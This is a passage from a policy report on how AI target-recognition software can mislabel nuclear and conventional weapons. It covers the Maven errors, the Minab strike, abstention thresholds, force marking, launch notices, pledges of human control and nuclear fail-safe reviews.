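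Some vulnerable teams protected themselves by automating nuclear launches or giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch, which could make a missed label much more dangerous. Kroenig and Massa say no real state has such an arrangement. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command system, even a non-nuclear one. Under those orders, an opponent could start a nuclear war by bombing a relay it believed was purely conventional, and the country's leaders would have no chance to ask whether the strike was a mistake.

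## Measures that reduce errors or limit their consequences

Governments can prevent or catch a wrong label at every stage between the sensor and the decision. Developers can test classifiers more thoroughly, operators can check more of the labels they receive, and states can make their nuclear and conventional forces easier to tell apart. Leaders can give themselves time to discover a mistake. The technical measures are the easiest to evaluate, but they cannot help where the sensors record nothing about the warhead.

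### Testing by condition

Developers can report accuracy separately for each sensor, viewing angle, terrain and type of weather instead of giving one average. Maven was about 60% accurate overall in 2024 but less than 30% accurate in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. If a quarter of the test pictures showed such conditions and the software labelled 30% of those correctly, it would have labelled 70% of the others correctly. A commander who knew only the average would expect twice as many correct labels in fog as the software would produce.

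Measuring a separate error rate for each combination of conditions requires much more testing, because the rule of three applies to each combination separately. But commanders can then restrict the software to conditions in which it has passed.

A simple program could enforce that limit by comparing the sensor and angle of each new picture with those in the tests. In the Air Force's 2021 test, this comparison would have shown that both had changed, even though the target-recognition software's confidence scores stayed high. It would miss changes that nobody records, such as a new type of launcher.

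### Letting the software answer "unknown"

A classifier can also abstain, which means that it gives no label when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person. Take an invented set of 1,000 launchers, which the software sorts into nuclear and conventional:

| Software's confidence | Launchers | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 600 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 200 | 10 |
| 70–90% | 120 | 24 |
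| Below 70% | 80 | 32 |

If the software labels everything, it makes 69 errors. The next table shows what happens as it abstains more often and leaves those cases to people, assuming they label 84% of them correctly, as Army analysts did in the 2024 Maven comparison. Their actual accuracy may be lower, because the software leaves them the hardest cases.

| Software answers only if its confidence is at least | Cases passed to people | Software's errors | People's errors | Total errors |
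|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 0 | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| 70% | 80 | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| 90% | 200 | 13 | 32 | 45 |
| 99% | 400 | 3 | 64 | 67 |

As the software passes more cases to people, its own errors almost disappear, but the total number of errors falls only at first. Beyond a certain point, people receive cases that the software would have labelled more accurately.

Abstention also takes time. If each case takes two minutes, ten analysts need 40 minutes for 200 cases. That is acceptable for a list of targets to strike next week. Let s be the software's confidence, W the harm done by a wrong label and D the harm done by the delay. If the scores are well calibrated and the person would get the answer right, passing on a case is worthwhile when

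(1 − s) × W > D, which means s < 1 − D ÷ W

If a wrong label is 100 times as harmful as the delay, the software should withhold a label whenever its confidence is below 99%. If a wrong label is only twice as harmful, the threshold falls to 50%, and with two categories the software would never withhold a label, because the likelier category always has a probability of at least 50%. A missile in flight brings the ratio closer to the second case, because each minute of delay uses up much of the time left to respond.

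A more basic problem with missiles in flight is that an officer who receives an uncertain case sees the same track and brightness as the software did. If the nuclear and conventional versions of a missile look alike, a well-calibrated program would abstain every time, and the officer would have no better way to judge the warhead. "Unknown" is still a better answer than a false "nuclear", because it prompts the officer to look for other evidence. But frightened leaders may treat an unknown warhead as a nuclear one, as American leaders did with Soviet aircraft in Cuba.

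Abstention might also have prevented few errors in the Air Force's 2021 test, because a 90% threshold has little effect if most of the software's scores are above it.

### Training, independent checks and displays

Training is relatively cheap, and the West Point experiment suggests that it may help, although selection could explain the cadets' better results. Crews need practice in rejecting false alarms, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked, as well as in reacting quickly. Exercises should run on separate equipment, because simulated data on live screens caused the false alarm of November 1979.

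The pace of operations limits how much people can check. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The paper, written by an Air Force officer, argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

US reviewers look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they notice something odd, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare satellite pictures and look for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Because a person must first become suspicious, the comparison may not happen when a target's record looks normal.

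At Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the school as part of a military base. According to Just Security, officers reportedly used those records to set the coordinates for the strike without checking them against current images. A second officer reading the same records would have been unlikely to catch the error, so an independent check needs different evidence, such as a recent photograph.

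Displays can make it more obvious when a label needs checking. Next to each label, a screen could show when somebody last confirmed it and whether the software has passed tests in similar conditions. For a dual-capable missile, it could also state that the sensors cannot identify the warhead. Similarly, Acton recommends in the final chapter of *Is It a Nuke?* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020) that before a commander attacks a weapon that might be nuclear, the analysts who judged how it is armed should state how confident they are.

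The evidence for such displays is mixed. In the aircraft experiment, cadets adjusted their trust when they learned how well an adviser had been tested, but civilians hardly did.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

After the strike, US Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before authorising a strike.

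These changes fit the failure. The school had been online for years, so a search of public sources could have exposed the old label.

Such checks could be practical. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the records behind 13,000 targets are out of date, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 760 targets over 38 days, or 20 a day. Only 117 of the flags would be correct, but a false flag would only require a second look. The software would still miss 13 outdated records.

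Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases, so the same error may return on another target list unless someone updates the databases. Users may also come to trust a target more because Maven has not flagged it. Some defence officials and outside experts remain concerned about deadly errors, and the public has no figures on how well the new checks work.

A similar check could find outdated labels on nuclear forces, but public sources would help less, because a missile brigade that receives a nuclear role is unlikely to announce it online.

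### Separating and marking forces

States can give a classifier the information it lacks by making nuclear and conventional weapons look different or keeping them in different places. Parthemore and Dill describe how Cold War treaties did this. Under START I, one visible sign of a B-1 bomber's role was whether it had a large blade-shaped antenna on top. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Soviet factories could keep building missile launchers that had a different number of axles from the banned SS-20's. Vehicles with a cargo section shorter than 14 metres could leave monitored sites freely.

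A missile launcher's axles are harder to disguise than its paint, and a satellite may be able to count them. Radar tracking a missile in flight can't detect either feature, so marking launchers as nuclear or conventional helps mainly before launch.

Separation also works only if the opponent believes it is real. During the Cold War, Norway and Denmark hosted Honest John rockets for conventional use only, although this American type could also carry nuclear warheads. Their leaders worried that opponents would assume the United States had secretly stored nuclear warheads nearby.

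The Air Force may convert its 30 conventional B-52 bombers back to a nuclear role. Parthemore and Dill want nuclear and conventional B-52s to remain distinguishable, by appearance or by base. They also oppose a nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. The manufacturer says that forces have used Tomahawks more than 2,350 times in operations. If a nuclear version entered service, an opponent could no longer assume from the type alone that an incoming Tomahawk was conventional.

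Acton goes further on intercontinental missiles, proposing that China, Russia and the United States agree not to acquire any whose warheads might be either nuclear or conventional. No state appeared to have such a missile in 2020, so none would have had to give anything up. But Parthemore and Dill cite a 2023 Pentagon report that China might be exploring conventional intercontinental missiles.

As an easier step, each state could declare whether each missile type it deploys is nuclear, conventional or dual-capable. These declarations could settle disputes like the one over the BrahMos, but they would not show which warhead a particular DF-26 was carrying.

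The treaties show that rivals can agree on distinguishing features and inspect them, but there is no comparable evidence that a marking has ever prevented a misidentification in a crisis.

### Why some states keep the ambiguity

One reason states use the same missile for conventional and nuclear warheads is that developing one missile costs less than developing two with the same range. Marking nuclear launchers can also endanger them, because it shows an opponent which ones to destroy. North Korea has many regional missiles but probably enough nuclear material to arm only a small fraction of them, so the conventional ones make the nuclear ones harder to find. Acton is unsure whether that is deliberate. Of China, Russia and the United States, he thinks China is the most likely to be using ambiguity to strengthen deterrence, though the evidence is far from definitive.

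He also explains why governments may neglect the danger even when they gain little from ambiguity. Ministries compare costs in money, and nobody can put a credible price on a small chance of nuclear war. People also tend to treat small probabilities as zero. In peacetime, the savings from a shared missile are obvious but the risk is not, and few powerful officials argue for reducing it.

Acton would require a civilian-led team to assess the escalation risk before the Pentagon buys a new type of ambiguous weapon. He expects officials to give the assessment too little weight, but thinks some attention is better than none.

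Parthemore and Dill argue that no state gains if an opponent mistakes its conventional attack for a nuclear one and retaliates. This is hard to dispute once a missile has been launched, but it may not persuade a government that values ambiguity as a threat and hopes never to fire.

### No-strike lists for nuclear command

Militaries already keep lists of places they must not attack. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* explains that Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A state could add an opponent's nuclear command posts, warning radars and communication relays to its list, so that software would warn planners who chose one as a target.

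A no-strike list of an opponent's nuclear-related sites is easy to draw up, but following it in a war could be a military disadvantage. Many of these sites also serve conventional forces, and commanders would have to leave them working. An opponent that discovered the list might also move conventional equipment to the protected sites.

A list also protects only what someone has entered correctly. Military experts told Semafor that the school at Minab would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Fixed radars are easy to list, but a mobile launcher may have moved by the next day.

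Acton's alternative is a formal assessment of the escalation risk before any strike on an ambiguous weapon, modelled on the US military's existing legal reviews. Unlike a list, it can account for the value of each target, but it takes longer and depends on planners realising that the target is ambiguous.

### Launch notices and assurances

A launch notice gives the other side information that its sensors cannot provide. Russia's notice before the 2024 Oreshnik strike probably helped Washington interpret the strike. Parthemore and Dill report that the United States and China have raised such notices in early nuclear talks, and they want the two governments to continue.

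Bayes' theorem shows how much information a launch notice can add, and how it can backfire. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state's next missile is nuclear. The state announces 90% of its conventional launches and would falsely announce 30% of its nuclear launches as conventional.

| | Chance that the missile is nuclear |
|---|---|
| Before considering notices | 20% |
| The state gave notice | 8% |
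| The state gave no notice | 64% |

The more reliably a state gives notice of its launches, the more alarming a launch without notice becomes. Notices also have to reach the people and software assessing the launch, which Norway's notice in 1995 did not. In a war, a state would hesitate to announce an attack that depended on surprise.

Acton suggests broader assurances that reveal less. For example, if no American aircraft were carrying nuclear weapons, the United States could say so repeatedly until it began loading them. But if the statements stopped, an opponent might take that as a sign that nuclear use was near.

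### Pledges of human control

The US–Chinese pledge that Presidents Biden and Xi made at their November 2024 meeting covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, 2025) notes that the two presidents also stressed the need to consider the risks carefully.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include classifying a missile as nuclear or conventional, but governments have not specified which actions count.

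American law is less specific. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to bar federal spending on using autonomous weapon systems to launch nuclear weapons, but it did not become law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That principle would still be met if a president believed a false label from an AI system and humans carried out the resulting decision.

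UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed on 1 December 2025 with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour, but still sees the resolution as a platform for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, considers it a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit.

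Officials from some governments without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They worry that a pledge of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that such doubts led the United States to drop the principle from a 2023 declaration on military AI that it wanted many countries to support.

By September 2026 the nuclear-armed states had not agreed on any definitions or held sustained talks on how to apply the principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Meanwhile, AI was becoming more common in the work that comes before a decision. In March the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "now integral" to his command's mission because it helps to interpret huge amounts of data, according to the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and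 Nuclear War* (2026).

### Why a human decision does not correct an earlier label

A person can reject a wrong label only if they have reason to doubt it. Suppose an analyst with access to the sensor data rejects 80% of wrong labels, and a second team with a different sensor independently rejects 80% of the rest. Then 4% of the wrong labels reach the president. If the president sees only the label, requiring a presidential decision does not reduce that figure.

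The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the strike on a school in Minab, which took place in a conventional war, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, human control did not prevent the strike, because the error was already in the information people used.

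Keeping a human in charge of a nuclear launch is valuable even when the leader cannot tell whether the AI's classification is right, because the leader can refuse to act on it or wait to see whether a nuclear explosion follows. This protection depends on the leader being willing and able to wait, so a policy of launching on warning removes much of it.

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation. It also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might prevent an AI classification from raising the alert level until a person entered confirmation from a separate sensor.

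### Fail-safe reviews and SIPRI's proposals

A nuclear fail-safe review is a regular, independent examination of how a state's nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take account of AI. It argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can adequately validate them.

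Reviewers could look beyond the formal command system and trace a label from the sensor to a leader's briefing. They could also insert a false label in an exercise and record who notices it. This would require people who understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that the builders of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

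A state can conduct such a review alone, without trusting an opponent. The United States did one in 2022, according to Su and colleagues, who want future reviews to cover AI model failures and threats to information security. Nobody can count the accidents a review prevents, but outsiders can find basic weaknesses. The 1980 investigation, for example, found that NORAD had kept no record of false data from its own computers.

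Su and colleagues also propose measures that states would have to agree on:

- A ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems would cover dual-capable platforms too, so that a state could not evade it by calling a drone conventional.
- Rules of conduct for AI-enabled forces could follow the US–Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities.
- Hotlines for incidents involving AI could help India and Pakistan in particular.

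A hotline is inexpensive, but India did not use its hotline with Pakistan after accidentally firing a missile into the country in 2022. Su and colleagues think distrust between governments makes a new forum on AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic, so they recommend starting with existing meetings.

### What other states could verify

| Measure | What an opponent could check | What it could not easily check |
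|---|---|---|
| Distinct bombers, launchers or bases | Satellite pictures, and inspections if a treaty allows them | What a particular weapon is carrying |
| Launch notices | Whether a launch matched the stated time and place | The warhead before impact |
| No-strike lists | Which sites the other side has attacked | The list and its exceptions |
| Human control | Published rules and procedures | How much software influenced a decision |
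| Testing and fail-safe reviews | Any results that the government publishes | Whether the results are complete |

Software is especially hard to verify because the same computer can run a program that only advises or one that acts on its own. A state could show inspectors one version and install another after they left. Showing them the real code or detailed test results might also help an opponent find weaknesses.

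Better testing, abstention and independent checks reduce a state's own errors whether or not anyone else can confirm that it uses them. But a promise that a missile is conventional helps only if the opponent believes it, so the state has to back the promise with evidence that the opponent can check for itself.
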